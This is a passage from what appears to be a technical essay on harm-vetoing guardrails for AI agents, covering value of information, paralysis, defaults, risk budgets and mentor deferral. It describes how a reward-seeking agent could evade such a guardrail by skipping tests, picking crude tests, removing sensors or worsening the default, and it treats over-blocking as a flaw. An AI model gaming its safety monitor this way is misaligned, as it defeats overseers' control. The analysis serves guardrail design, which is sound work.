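More accurate evidence can make the mismatch larger. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) describes a regulator who has to approve or reject a policy for one population after a study of another. The effect in the study population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and the effect in the target population lies within 1 of it. The regulator also believes that the target effect averages zero, so if it is −3 in the bad case, it must be 3 in the good case.

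Before the study, approving the policy whatever the study finds has an expected effect of 0, the same as rejecting it, so the regulator approves if ties go to approval. But if the regulator takes the worst case after each result, a more accurate study makes this blanket approval look worse. If the study is right 75% of the time, the worst-case effects average −0.5. If it identifies the study population's effect with certainty, the worst effect is −3 after a bad result and 1 after a good one, for an average of −1. In both cases, blanket approval looks worse than rejection.

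The regulator is not really worse off if she can respond to the study, because approving only after a good result from the perfect study guarantees her an average gain of 0.5. The rule misvalues blanket approval because taking the worst case after each result leaves out her belief that a bad case of −3 goes with a good case of 3. Lim proves that, if every prior gives the same forecast of the data, this mismatch disappears exactly when the ambiguity concerns only differences that the data cannot reveal and the priors let those differences vary separately. More informative data are then never worse for someone who takes the worst case after each result. The feed-line theories fail this condition, because each one links a high risk after one coin result to a low risk after the other.

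### Commitment or dislike of information

Siniscalchi thinks "information aversion" is the wrong name for these refusals. A player who chooses not to learn the urn gives up information, but she also gets to choose by her current standard. If she learns the urn, her later self will choose by a different one. Siniscalchi compares this to a person who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2. That preference doesn't show that the person likes risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. A fair test of the player's attitude to information would let her commit to a plan whether or not she learns anything. Information could then never have negative value for her, because she could plan to ignore it.

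He also gives an example in which the loss from being unable to commit to a plan exactly cancels the gain from information. A third of the balls in an urn are black, and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Without information, the player can bet 10 on "black or yellow" or 10 on red, and the maxmin values of these bets are 3.33 and 0. If she first learns whether the ball is yellow, she can plan to bet on "black or yellow" when it is and on red when it isn't. That plan pays if the ball is red or yellow, so its value is 6.67. But once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she will bet on black, because the lowest chance of black is then 1/3 and the lowest chance of red is 0. She will therefore win if the ball is black or yellow, which is worth 3.33, the same as without information.

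Being unable to commit to a plan also matters under other cautious rules. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) studies a person who opens boxes in search of a prize and wants to minimise her greatest possible regret. If she cannot commit to a search plan, starting the search is less valuable to her.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves a simple version of Siniscalchi's point. Under maxmin, free information has a value of at least zero if the available policies include every *constant policy*, one that takes the same action whatever the information. Without all the constant policies, its value can be negative. In his example, a gamble pays 1 if a visible signal matches a hidden state and loses 1 if it doesn't. Under one distribution they always match, and under the other they never do. Doing nothing guarantees 0. But if the decision maker has to gamble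 after one signal and do nothing after the other, she can guarantee an expected payoff of only −0.5.

Iskandar notes that analysts deciding which research to fund can always choose not to act on the results, so information never has negative value for them. A guardrail doesn't always have that choice, because once the toss is visible, the worst-case veto rules out the constant policy "Run the batch whatever the coin shows". Giving the guardrail the commitment that Siniscalchi's player wants would mean keeping an approval in force regardless of later readings, and the previous section showed how an agent could exploit that.

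Worst-case reasoning can also make information more valuable, as Iskandar shows. Suppose each of two actions wins 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other, and the decision maker considers every probability for the two states possible. Each action guarantees only −1, but knowing the state guarantees 1, so that knowledge is worth 2 under maxmin, compared with at most 1 under any single probability in her set.

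*Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity* (Li, 2015) studies something closer to a real dislike of information. It considers people who hold a fixed bet and can't act on what they learn, so commitment is not a factor. Someone is *averse to partial information* if she would rather learn everything at the end than learn part of it earlier. Li proves that this is equivalent to *event complementarity*, under which a bet on a combined event is worth at least as much as separate bets on its parts put together.

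Under maxmin, learning more can lower the value of a bet on Ellsberg's urn. A bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, while a bet on either color alone is worth 0. Suppose the player holds the combined bet and will hear partway through whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the lowest chance that it is black is 0. The lowest chance of hearing "yellow" is also 0. Working backwards, she therefore values the bet at 0 instead of 2/3, although the news changes neither the bet nor her options.

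Siniscalchi assumes that people care only about which outcomes they get in each state, not when they learn of them. Li's result depends on dropping this assumption. Li proves that ambiguity aversion implies aversion to partial information under maxmin. Ambiguity-averse people with *multiplier preferences*, which penalise a distribution for being far from a reference distribution, are instead indifferent to partial information. Under a broader family of rules, an ambiguity-averse person may like it.

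An ordinary guardrail's harm figure for a plan does not depend on when information arrives. But a guardrail that uses a rectangular set works backwards through the plan, as Li's player does, so an agent can lower the figure by removing a sensor.

In Li's model, the decision maker always welcomes complete information, but a more detailed partial report can be worse than a less detailed one. The feed-line example is similar. The guardrail blocks every batch if it is given only the coin's result, but if it is also told where the residue is, it allows the half of the batches that would use the clean line, at no risk.

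### A threshold is enough

The veto has a second problem with evidence, which can arise even with a single theory. Suppose the theory gives a seal an equal chance of being sound or worn. Running a pump has a harm probability of 0.01 if the seal is sound and 0.09 if it is worn, and C is 0.06. A free test would show whether the seal is sound or worn.

The plant's owner gains 1 if the pump runs without harm and loses about 15.7 if it causes harm. Running the pump is therefore worthwhile for the owner exactly when the probability of harm is below 0.06, so the threshold matches the owner's trade-off. But the agent earns 1 for a harmless run and nothing otherwise.

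| | No test | Test finds seal sound | Test finds seal worn | Average with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm probability if the pump runs | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| verdict | allow | allow | veto | veto half the time |
| agent's expected reward | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.495 |
| owner's expected utility | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.42 |

The test raises the owner's expected utility from about 0.17 to 0.42, as expected from Good's theorem, since the guardrail gives the verdicts an expected-utility maximiser would choose. But the test also cuts the agent's expected reward almost in half, so an agent that plans ahead would skip it, and would give up as much as 0.455 of its reward to avoid it.

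The conflict comes from the agent's indifference to harm. Anyone who puts the loss above about 10.1 would want the test, because running the pump with a worn seal is not worthwhile at that loss. An owner who puts it at 5 would, like the agent, lose from the test, because the guardrail would block runs she considers worth the risk. So with one prior, evidence can make the guardrail do worse for its owner only if C differs from her trade-off.

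The worst-case veto can harm the owner even if C is right. With the same gain and loss, an untested feed-line batch is worth about 0.17 to her under both theories. Once the guardrail receives the coin's result, it blocks the batch and she gets nothing.

A threshold also gives the agent a reason to choose its tests selectively. If the harm probability with a worn seal were 0.13, the average would be 0.07 and the guardrail would block an untested run. The agent would now want a test, and it would prefer a crude one to an accurate one. An accurate test would get the run approved half the time. A test that passes every sound seal and 71% of the worn ones would get it approved about 85% of the time, because the harm probability after a pass is just under 0.06. Accidents would then occur in about 5.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% under the accurate test. An owner who put the loss from an accident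 at 30 would want to run the pump only if the harm probability were below about 0.03, so she would be worse off with the crude test than with no test. This is a reason to let someone other than the agent choose the tests.

Operations researchers met the same problem in the 1970s. In *chance-constrained programming*, a planner maximises an objective while keeping the probability of breaking some constraint below a limit. An agent that maximises reward under a veto with a fixed threshold is solving such a problem. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which sample information has a negative value and perfect information has an even lower one.

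The pump can produce the same ordering. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every completed run, harmful or not, so it is certain to earn 1 if nobody tests. A monitor raises an alarm in 2% of runs, and the probability of harm is 0.5 after an alarm and about 0.04 otherwise. The guardrail vetoes the runs with alarms, which lowers the agent's expected earnings by 0.02. A perfect forecast would identify the 5% of runs that would cause harm, and the guardrail would veto all of them, which would lower expected earnings by 0.05. A limit on the probability of harm allows some harmful runs when nobody knows which ones they will be, and information leads the guardrail to veto some of them.

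Researchers argued for years over whether this discredits the method. Charnes and Cooper (1975), who had invented chance-constrained programming, replied to Blau's dilemma, which they described as having two parts: both values are negative, and perfect information is worth less than a sample. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, concluded that the method was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, answered that Hogan, Morris and Thompson had misanalysed their own simple example.

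Jagannathan (1985) tried to remove the anomaly by giving the planner a utility function, under which information never has negative expected value. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that this changes the problem and so doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

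LaValle's objection applies to the pump example. Replacing the threshold with a loss of 15.7 leaves every verdict in the table unchanged but reverses the sign of the test's value, because harm now counts as a loss even when its probability is below the limit. For a guardrail, it then matters in practice whose utility function is used to decide whether to run the test. Letting the owner control testing solves the problem without changing the veto, provided the owner knows which tests are available.

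### Trials that the veto blocks

Ambiguity can persist because people must choose to learn the probabilities, and ambiguity aversion can weaken their incentive to do so. Li makes this point in reply to critics who sometimes call ambiguity a temporary problem that learning will eventually solve. A veto can also prevent learning, even when the agent welcomes evidence, by blocking the actions that would produce it.

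In the reactor example with α at 0.005, the third theory has a posterior of 0.01 and gives the temperature increase a harm probability of 0.60, so the guardrail blocks the increase. If the operators raised the temperature once without harm, the theory's posterior would fall to about 0.004, which is below the cut-off. The theory would then drop out of the credible set, and the guardrail would allow every further increase. But the guardrail blocks that first trial too, so unless other evidence arrives, the posterior stays at 0.01 and the veto is permanent. A very low cut-off also left the agent with few arms to learn from in the exploding-bandit experiment.

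An averaging veto allows this trial, since the average harm probability is only 0.0087, but it can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the third theory's posterior is 0.10, with the other two still in the ratio of ten to one. The average is then about 0.062, and a guardrail with C at 0.06 blocks the increase. With the pump owner's gain and loss, a single increase has an expected utility of about −0.04, so a short-sighted expected-utility maximiser would also decline it. A maximiser who could repeat the increase once if the first did no harm would accept. After a harmless first increase, the average harm probability would fall to about 0.028 and the second increase would be worth about 0.53, so the two-step plan would be worth about 0.46. The averaging veto still blocks the trial because it takes into account only the trial's own risk, not the value of what the trial would reveal. Using the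 worst case makes the problem more common, because even a theory with a small posterior can then lead to a veto of the trial that would test it.

Research on bandits shows that a learner can combine worst-case reasoning with exploration. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every arm, and in every round an adversary picks one from the true hypothesis's set. The learner rates an arm by the lowest expected reward it considers possible. In a simple version of the algorithm, the learner starts with a narrow guess about what is possible and plays one arm for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the guess, the learner widens the guess to include that average. Until the guess is widened, an unfamiliar arm tends to look better than it is, so the learner tries it.

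The learner is thus pessimistic about what the adversary will do and optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak measure its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. Over T rounds, the regret of their best efficient algorithm grows roughly as √T, so it rises about tenfold when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The worst-case veto, by contrast, is pessimistic about which hypothesis is true, which is the uncertainty that trials could reduce.

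Copying the optimistic learner would be reckless in a chemical plant. Rewards in Kosoy and Pathak's game are bounded and the game continues for T rounds whatever the learner does, so the learner can always recover from a bad arm. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) criticises much of reinforcement learning for a similar assumption, *ergodicity*, that an agent can get from any state to any other. An algorithm designed for a world where no mistake is permanent may fail catastrophically if some mistakes can't be undone.

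An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its performance from its current position eventually approaches the best possible in any computable environment. Such an agent can never be sure that an untested course of action wouldn't yield more reward, so it has to keep trying everything. The proof assumes that no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

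Suppose a course of action stays available and has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance that the agent has been destroyed is at least 63% after 100 tries and above 99.99% after 1,000. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, with probability one, either the agent is eventually destroyed or destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They call the agent incapacitated in the second case, because a capable agent in the real world normally has ways to destroy itself. The definition of optimality gives no protection, since an agent caught in a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as possible from there.

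The theorem applies to agents that explore forever and rule out no computable environment in advance. It doesn't imply that a limited trial is a mistake, and the reactor case requires only enough evidence to remove one theory. But a limited trial can still be dangerous. If its only evidence is the absence of harm, then the more strongly a harmless result would count against a theory, the more likely the trial is to cause harm if that theory is true. The third theory gives one temperature increase a 0.40 chance of being harmless, so a harmless result multiplies the theory's weight by 0.40.

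Smaller steps don't avoid this. Suppose each increase is so small that the third theory gives it a harm probability of 0.04, while the other theories give it zero. With C at 0.05, the guardrail allows these increases, and the third theory drops out after 18 harmless steps. But if that theory is true, the chance of an accident within 18 steps is 52%, not much below the 60% risk of a single full increase.

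Evidence from other sources doesn't have this drawback. Suppose the third theory is that the reactor has a hot spot, and a scan would detect a hot spot 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. A clear scan would cut the theory's posterior from 0.01 to about 0.001, which would remove it from the credible set before anyone raises the temperature. If no such scan exists, someone has to decide whether the trial is worth the risk. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose leaving exploration to a mentor.

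## Paralysis: when every option is vetoed

An agent can usually do something else if the guardrail blocks a trial. It has a harder problem when the guardrail blocks every option, including doing nothing.

Suppose a sensor indicates that a reactor is overheating. Under the "hot" theory, the reading is right, and waiting may cause an accident. Under the "faulty sensor" theory, the reading is wrong, and emergency cooling may crack the vessel. Each theory has a posterior probability of 0.5, and C is 0.05.

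| Option | Harm under the hot theory | Harm under the faulty-sensor theory | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| emergency cooling | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The worst-case veto blocks both options. Maxmin always selects the option with the least bad worst case, however bad that is, so here it selects emergency cooling.

The reactor keeps running while the guardrail blocks every option. Doing nothing has the same result as choosing to wait, which is the worse option by the guardrail's own measure. The exploding-bandit experiment avoided this problem by ending the episode when the guardrail vetoed all ten arms, which gave the agent a harmless exit that the guardrail never checked. Decision theorists often make a similar assumption. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, defines a choice rule as selecting at least one option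 from every menu, and notes that some theorists address doubts about this requirement by stipulating that the decision maker can always abstain or keep the status quo.

The worst-case rule causes the stall in this example. Neither theory puts both options over the threshold, and an averaging veto allows both. But a threshold can also cause a stall without the worst-case rule. Suppose an agent proposes switching from a plant's main pump to its backup. If the pipes are weak, the probability of harm is 0.10 with the backup and 0.09 with the main pump. If the pipes are sound, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. The worst-case veto blocks both pumps. If the weak-pipe theory has a posterior of 0.6, the averages are 0.068 and 0.058, so an averaging veto blocks both as well.

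### Sunstein's charge and the replies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) made the same complaint about health and environmental law in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. In its strongest forms, the *precautionary principle* puts the burden of proof on those who create potential risks, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein rejects the principle in this form because it "leads in no direction at all". In the cases that matter, every option creates some risk, so the principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

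One response to paralysis is to limit which harms count. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains that the weak version of the precautionary principle is restricted to threats of serious or irreversible damage, while the strong version is not. A guardrail's designers could adopt a similar restriction. If only one pump accident in ten would be catastrophic, and only catastrophes count, the highest probabilities of harm fall to 0.010 and 0.009 and both pumps pass. However, the guardrail then no longer checks for lesser accidents, and the restriction does not prevent paralysis when every option risks a catastrophe.

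Another reply is to demand better evidence of a threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists how plausible a threat must be among the questions such principles raise. In the guardrail, the cut-off α sets that threshold. Raising α removes far-fetched theories, which was enough to end the agent's paralysis in the bandit. It doesn't help with the reactor or the pumps, because the theories that cause the paralysis there have posteriors of 0.5 and 0.6. Designers also can't raise α freely, since the guarantee of Bengio and colleagues fails if α is too large.

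Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, combines these limits. In his version of the principle, a knowledge condition and a harm condition together trigger a precaution. The precaution must be proportionate, and decision makers should avoid rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A guardrail would fit the spirit of these requirements only if whatever happens after a veto could pass the test that produced the veto, and waiting for the reactor to explode or cool down by itself does not pass it.

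Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a way of shifting the burden of proof on safety, so that firms must research the risks they create. On this reading the principle can guide a decision, because the burden falls on whoever proposes an activity and not on the regulator who refuses it. That seems right for a new pesticide whose absence would do little harm, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's objection in cases where refusal is itself dangerous.

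A principle that compares options with each other avoids the charge of paralysis. Stewart discusses one that Peterson proposed in 2006. Roughly, it rules out an act that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, unless the chances are negligible. It can't rule out both acts in a pair. If the theories disagree about which act is more dangerous, as they do for the reactor, it rules out neither.

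But this principle allows few trade-offs. Stewart, generalising a result of Peterson's, proves that it can't hold if there is even one pair of options with the same possible outcomes where the riskier option is acceptable, for example because its good outcomes are also more likely. The proof doesn't assume that the decision maker can compare every pair of options, so the conflict remains even if some values can't be compared.

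Stewart explores using the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. The first stage keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one credible distribution, and a precautionary rule then chooses among those. For the reactor, cooling is best under the hot theory and waiting is best under the faulty-sensor theory, so the first stage keeps both. If the second stage uses maxmin, it picks cooling. For the pumps, suppose the savings from the switch outweigh a 0.01 chance of harm. The backup is then best under both theories, so the first stage keeps only the backup. This procedure always leaves an option, but it does so by giving up the fixed limit on harm that a veto is supposed to enforce.

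### Judging an action against a default

Designers who want to keep a veto can base it on how much an action increases the probability of harm over a default, rather than on the total probability of harm. The default is what happens if the guardrail blocks the action.

For each credible theory *i*, let *h*ᵢ(*a*) be the probability of harm if the agent takes action *a*, and *h*ᵢ(*d*) the probability under the default. The guardrail vetoes the action if

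max over *i* of [*h*ᵢ(*a*) − *h*ᵢ(*d*)] > *m*,

where *m* is the largest increase the designers accept. With the main pump as the default, switching to the backup adds 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 under the weak-pipe theory and 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 under the other. If *m* is 0.02, the guardrail allows the switch, which the absolute veto at 0.05 rejected. The default adds nothing to itself under any theory, so it always passes and the guardrail can't block everything.

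Comparing the two maxima, 0.10 and 0.09, would be simpler. For the pumps, this gives the same difference as comparing theory by theory, 0.01, but for the reactor the results differ. With waiting as the default, the maxima are 0.07 for cooling and 0.08 for waiting, so cooling looks slightly safer. In the theory-by-theory comparison, cooling adds 0.07 if the sensor is faulty, so the guardrail vetoes it.

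The theory-by-theory test is always at least as strict as comparing maxima. Under the theory that makes the action most dangerous, the default's harm is at most the default's own maximum, so the increase there is at least as large as the difference between the maxima. If the true theory is in the credible set, the theory-by-theory test also guarantees that an approved action raises the *true* probability of harm by at most *m*, whereas comparing maxima guarantees only that the upper limit on harm rises by at most *m*. If the sensor is faulty, an agent that relied on the maxima would add a 7% chance of a cracked vessel to a situation that had no danger.

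The stricter test also has a drawback. Like Bewley's rule, it favours whichever option the designers call the default. The guardrail vetoes cooling if waiting is the default, but it vetoes waiting if cooling is the default, because waiting then adds 0.08 under the hot theory. The agent always has a permitted option, but where the theories disagree sharply, the choice of default determines which option that is.

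The remedy therefore depends on a good default, just as the guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* depends on silence being safe. The guardrail compares the risk of harm if the system answers with the risk if it stays silent, so it needs no separate assumption about how high the background risk is. This comparison is reasonable for assigning responsibility, since the system shouldn't take the blame for harm it can't affect, but it can make the test oddly lenient when the background risk is high. The guardrail measures the rise in log-odds, so with a trigger λ of 0.5 it would allow an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.50 to 0.60 (a rise of 0.41) but withhold one that raised it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 (a rise of 0.69).

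An agent may also be able to make the default worse. If it lets the coolant run low before asking to start a risky pump, the risk the pump adds will look small. The guardrail would have to catch the earlier neglect, but there may have been no action for it to check.

Designers can use maxmin only to choose the default. They list the available fallbacks, such as waiting, emergency cooling or a controlled shutdown, and choose the one with the lowest worst-case harm. The guardrail then vetoes departures from that default that add too much risk. In the reactor example, this makes cooling the default by a narrow margin. The list needs updating as conditions change, because a fallback that is safe at one temperature may be dangerous at another.

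### When refusing is dangerous

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, warn against assuming that withholding text is the safest default. They consider a language model that can produce any finite string, and a policy that forbids some of those strings. They prove that if no algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids, then any guardrail that blocks all the forbidden strings also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, which may include a warning about a danger or the remedy for it. The theorem gives no error rate, so it doesn't show that such losses are common, but it does mean that a guardrail can't always be made safer just by blocking more.

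The problem is easier to see with a moving car. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail that replaces dangerous actions instead of refusing them. They borrowed the design from control engineering, where the monitor in a *safety filter* predicts whether an action will make a later failure unavoidable, and a fallback policy takes over if so.

Both parts come from one calculation. The designers define a margin that measures the distance from failure, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. The value of a situation is

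max over policies of (min over time of the margin).

This value is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid it. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable. The monitor calculates the corresponding value for a proposed action, and if it is zero or below, the fallback policy replaces the action with the one that has the highest value. Some action always has the highest value, even when every value is negative, so this guardrail, like maxmin, can't stall.

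Pandya and colleagues treat the agent's information as identifying a single state of the world. They note that it may fit several states, in which case the agent has to avoid failure in all of them. That version would be a worst-case rule like the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, but it would correct actions instead of vetoing them.

ReGuard is a guardrail trained by reinforcement learning on a small language model with about a billion parameters. In the driving simulation, the car has no brake and moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step, the model reads a description of the scene and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. In the first test, each system did all the driving itself.

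| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| controller with exact knowledge of the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| model trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard was almost never too cautious, wrongly flagging about 1% of the actions from which the best policy could still have recovered. More often it was too permissive, recognising only 56% of the actions that did lead to failure, because it overestimated its own ability to recover.

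In the second test, ReGuard supervised three other language models and intervened only when its monitor predicted trouble. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a monitor that could only stop the run. The stop-only monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before a crash. It got no more cars to the goal than the unsupervised models did, whereas ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. The test treated stopping as harmless, as the exploding bandit did, but a real car at speed can't stop harmlessly.

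Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only monitor hardly helped. The monitor had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step, and by then it was often too late to steer away. Any veto that hands control to a default can have the same problem. The default may be safe when the agent begins a course of action but useless by the time the guardrail intervenes, so the default and the guardrail need to be designed together.

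The shopping experiment has the same structure, with money in place of obstacles. An agent starts with a cart that costs more than the user's $50 budget, and it can remove at most five items before checkout. Blocking every removal would leave the user with an over-budget order. ReGuard kept the final total within budget for seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), compared with five (62.5%) for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. With only eight carts, the difference between ReGuard and its base model is weak evidence that the training helped.

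Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as a guardrail that could only give advice. A second language model played the driver, and ReGuard warned it when its intended action looked dangerous. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent, success rose only from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver, not its ability to find the correct action.

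These are small simulations, and current models might drive much better than the ones tested without special training. ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and its training requires a simulator that reliably detects failures, which a chemical plant may not have for the accidents that matter most. The finding about stopping doesn't depend on these details, because the car has no brake and a better monitor wouldn't add one.

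### Deferring to a mentor

When no action looks safe, an agent can also hand the decision to someone else. Cohen and Hutter build this option into their pessimistic agent. At each step, the agent takes the most probable world models that together make up a share β of the posterior, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value across them. A policy's value is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

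The agent then decides whether to let a *mentor*, who may be a human, choose the action. It samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.70, the agent's worst case is 0.50, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 0.10. A larger gap makes deferring more likely, but the agent sometimes defers even when the gap is small.

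To avoid paralysis, the agent always defers to the mentor when its best worst-case value is zero. Maxmin would still select a policy, but the choice would be arbitrary because every policy has the same worst-case value.

The first main result is that, with probability one, the value of the agent's own policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the mentor's or exceeds it. The probability of deferring also falls to zero with probability one. The proof assumes that the agent's countably many world models include the true world, that its mentor models include the mentor's policy, and that both have positive priors. It also assumes that every reward the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive amount, so that the zero-value case arises only finitely often.

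As long as the mentor might do noticeably better than the agent, the agent keeps deferring from time to time, and each time it sees more of what the mentor's choices lead to. Its leading world models come to agree about those consequences. The worst-case value of copying the mentor is then close to the true value, and the agent won't settle for a policy with a lower worst-case value. The mentor thus carries out the trials that a veto would have blocked.

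The second result, on safety, is that with high probability the agent will not cause an unprecedented event, such as the release of a toxic gas, unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. They only need a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise it. The agent's world models must also include everything in a matching complexity class, and the true world must be among them.

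To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true world that is identical until the event happens, after which every reward is zero forever. The two make the same predictions until then, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed. The same supermartingale argument that protects the true theory in the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues shows that the true world's posterior seldom falls far, so the twin's seldom does either. The models outside the agent's set together hold less than 1 − β of the posterior, so a twin with more than that must be in the set. Any policy that would immediately cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent picks another policy, or defers if none has a value above zero.

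The probability that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior. If the twin's prior is 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.99995. More complicated events have twins with smaller priors, so they require a higher β. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent that is very unlikely to cause the first leak is also unlikely to try the first safe use of a new catalyst, unless the mentor tries it first. If the mentor does and the rewards continue, this refutes the twin for that event, which then no longer holds the agent back.

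In Cohen and Hutter's online summary, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act and would be less likely to surpass humans. He is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. In a comment on the summary, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says the agent might end up always deferring to its mentor. The first theorem rules this out for any fixed β below one, but it gives no time by which deferral must decline, so in practice the agent could still be paralysed without its mentor.

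The theory assumes that the mentor answers at once. In a plant, asking a human is a default like any other, with its own probability of harm. Suppose each minute of delay brings a 1% chance of an accident under the hot theory. Waiting ten minutes for an operator then carries a risk of almost 10%, more than the 7% worst case for emergency cooling. A guardrail that vetoes the cooling and calls the operator therefore chooses the more dangerous option by its own standard. The mentor has to give instructions for such emergencies in advance.

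The model also includes no penalty for using the mentor's time. The probability of deferring approaches zero, but the total number of requests may still grow without limit. If the probability at step *t* were 1/*t*, the mentor would get about 14 requests in the first million steps, and if it were 1/√*t*, about 2,000. Designers could subtract a penalty from the mentor's value before the comparison. The agent would then defer less often, but it might never learn to match a mentor whose advantage was smaller than the penalty.

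A less competent mentor doesn't necessarily hold the agent back. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. In the long run, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the first theorem guarantees only mentor-level performance, and the rule for deferring favours the mentor because it compares the agent's worst case with the mentor's value in a randomly drawn world. If the agent's plan is actually worth 0.8 but has a worst case of 0.4, the agent will sometimes defer to a mentor worth 0.6.

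The safety theorem is more vulnerable to a poor mentor because it places no limit on what the mentor does. It rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause one. Such a mentor may be easier to find than it sounds, because the mentor chooses actions rather than just approving the agent's. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to stumble into that sequence unaided. A guardrail loses this advantage if it responds to a veto by asking an operator to approve the agent's plan. Asking the operator what to do would preserve more of this advantage.

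## Judging actions one at a time

A sequence of actions can end in disaster even though no single step looks dangerous. A guardrail that checks each step separately can miss such a sequence, and it can also block steps that would be safe in combination. Some of these faults come from reviewing steps separately, so an averaging veto has them too, while others arise only when the veto judges by the worst case.

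### Small risks that add up

In the exploding bandit, Bengio and colleagues saw many deaths with the threshold C at 0.1, even under the guardrail that knew the true theory, because 25 actions that each have a 0.1 probability of harm bring the chance of at least one harm to about 0.93. A lower threshold only delays this. If C is 0.05 and every action is at that limit, the chance passes one half at the 14th action.

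The averaging veto shares this fault, although its total may grow more slowly. In the reactor example, the average harm probability of one temperature increase is 0.0087, and the average probability of at least one accident over 25 increases is about 0.068. The total would be about 0.20 if 0.0087 applied afresh to each increase, but every harmless increase is evidence against the more dangerous theories. With C at 0.05, the averaging veto allows all 25 increases even though the total exceeds C. A worst-case veto with α at 0.05 also allows all 25, because the highest harm probability in its credible set is 0.02. Under the theory that gives this figure, the total is about 0.40.

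*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies the trigger λ to each answer and a second limit to the whole deployment. The second limit is on the rise in the log-odds of harm compared with withholding every answer. The paper acknowledges that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect, so keeping each answer below λ doesn't guarantee that the system stays within the second limit. Suppose λ is slightly above 0.1 and each of 50 answers raises the log-odds by 0.1. If the rises simply add, the odds of harm grow by a factor of about 148, so a probability of 0.001 rises to about 0.13.

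The separate rises may not add up to the total. For example, two answers might each recommend a dose of medicine that is safe alone but toxic when combined with the other. The guardrail can detect this if its record of the conversation includes the earlier answer, which the paper makes optional. Designers would still have to show how the separate rises relate to the total before deriving a limit on one from a limit on the other.

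### Risk budgets

A *risk budget* is a limit on the total probability of harm over a task. The simplest way to enforce one uses the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If a task has *n* steps and a budget of R, limiting the probability of harm at each step to R/*n* therefore keeps the total within R. The sum can overstate the total probability because it double-counts cases in which two events both happen.

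For R = 0.05 and 25 steps, the limit is 0.002 per step. If the risks were independent, the exact limit would be 0.00205, so the bound is only slightly stricter than necessary when the risks are small. For 25 steps with a risk of 0.1 each, the sum is 2.5, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

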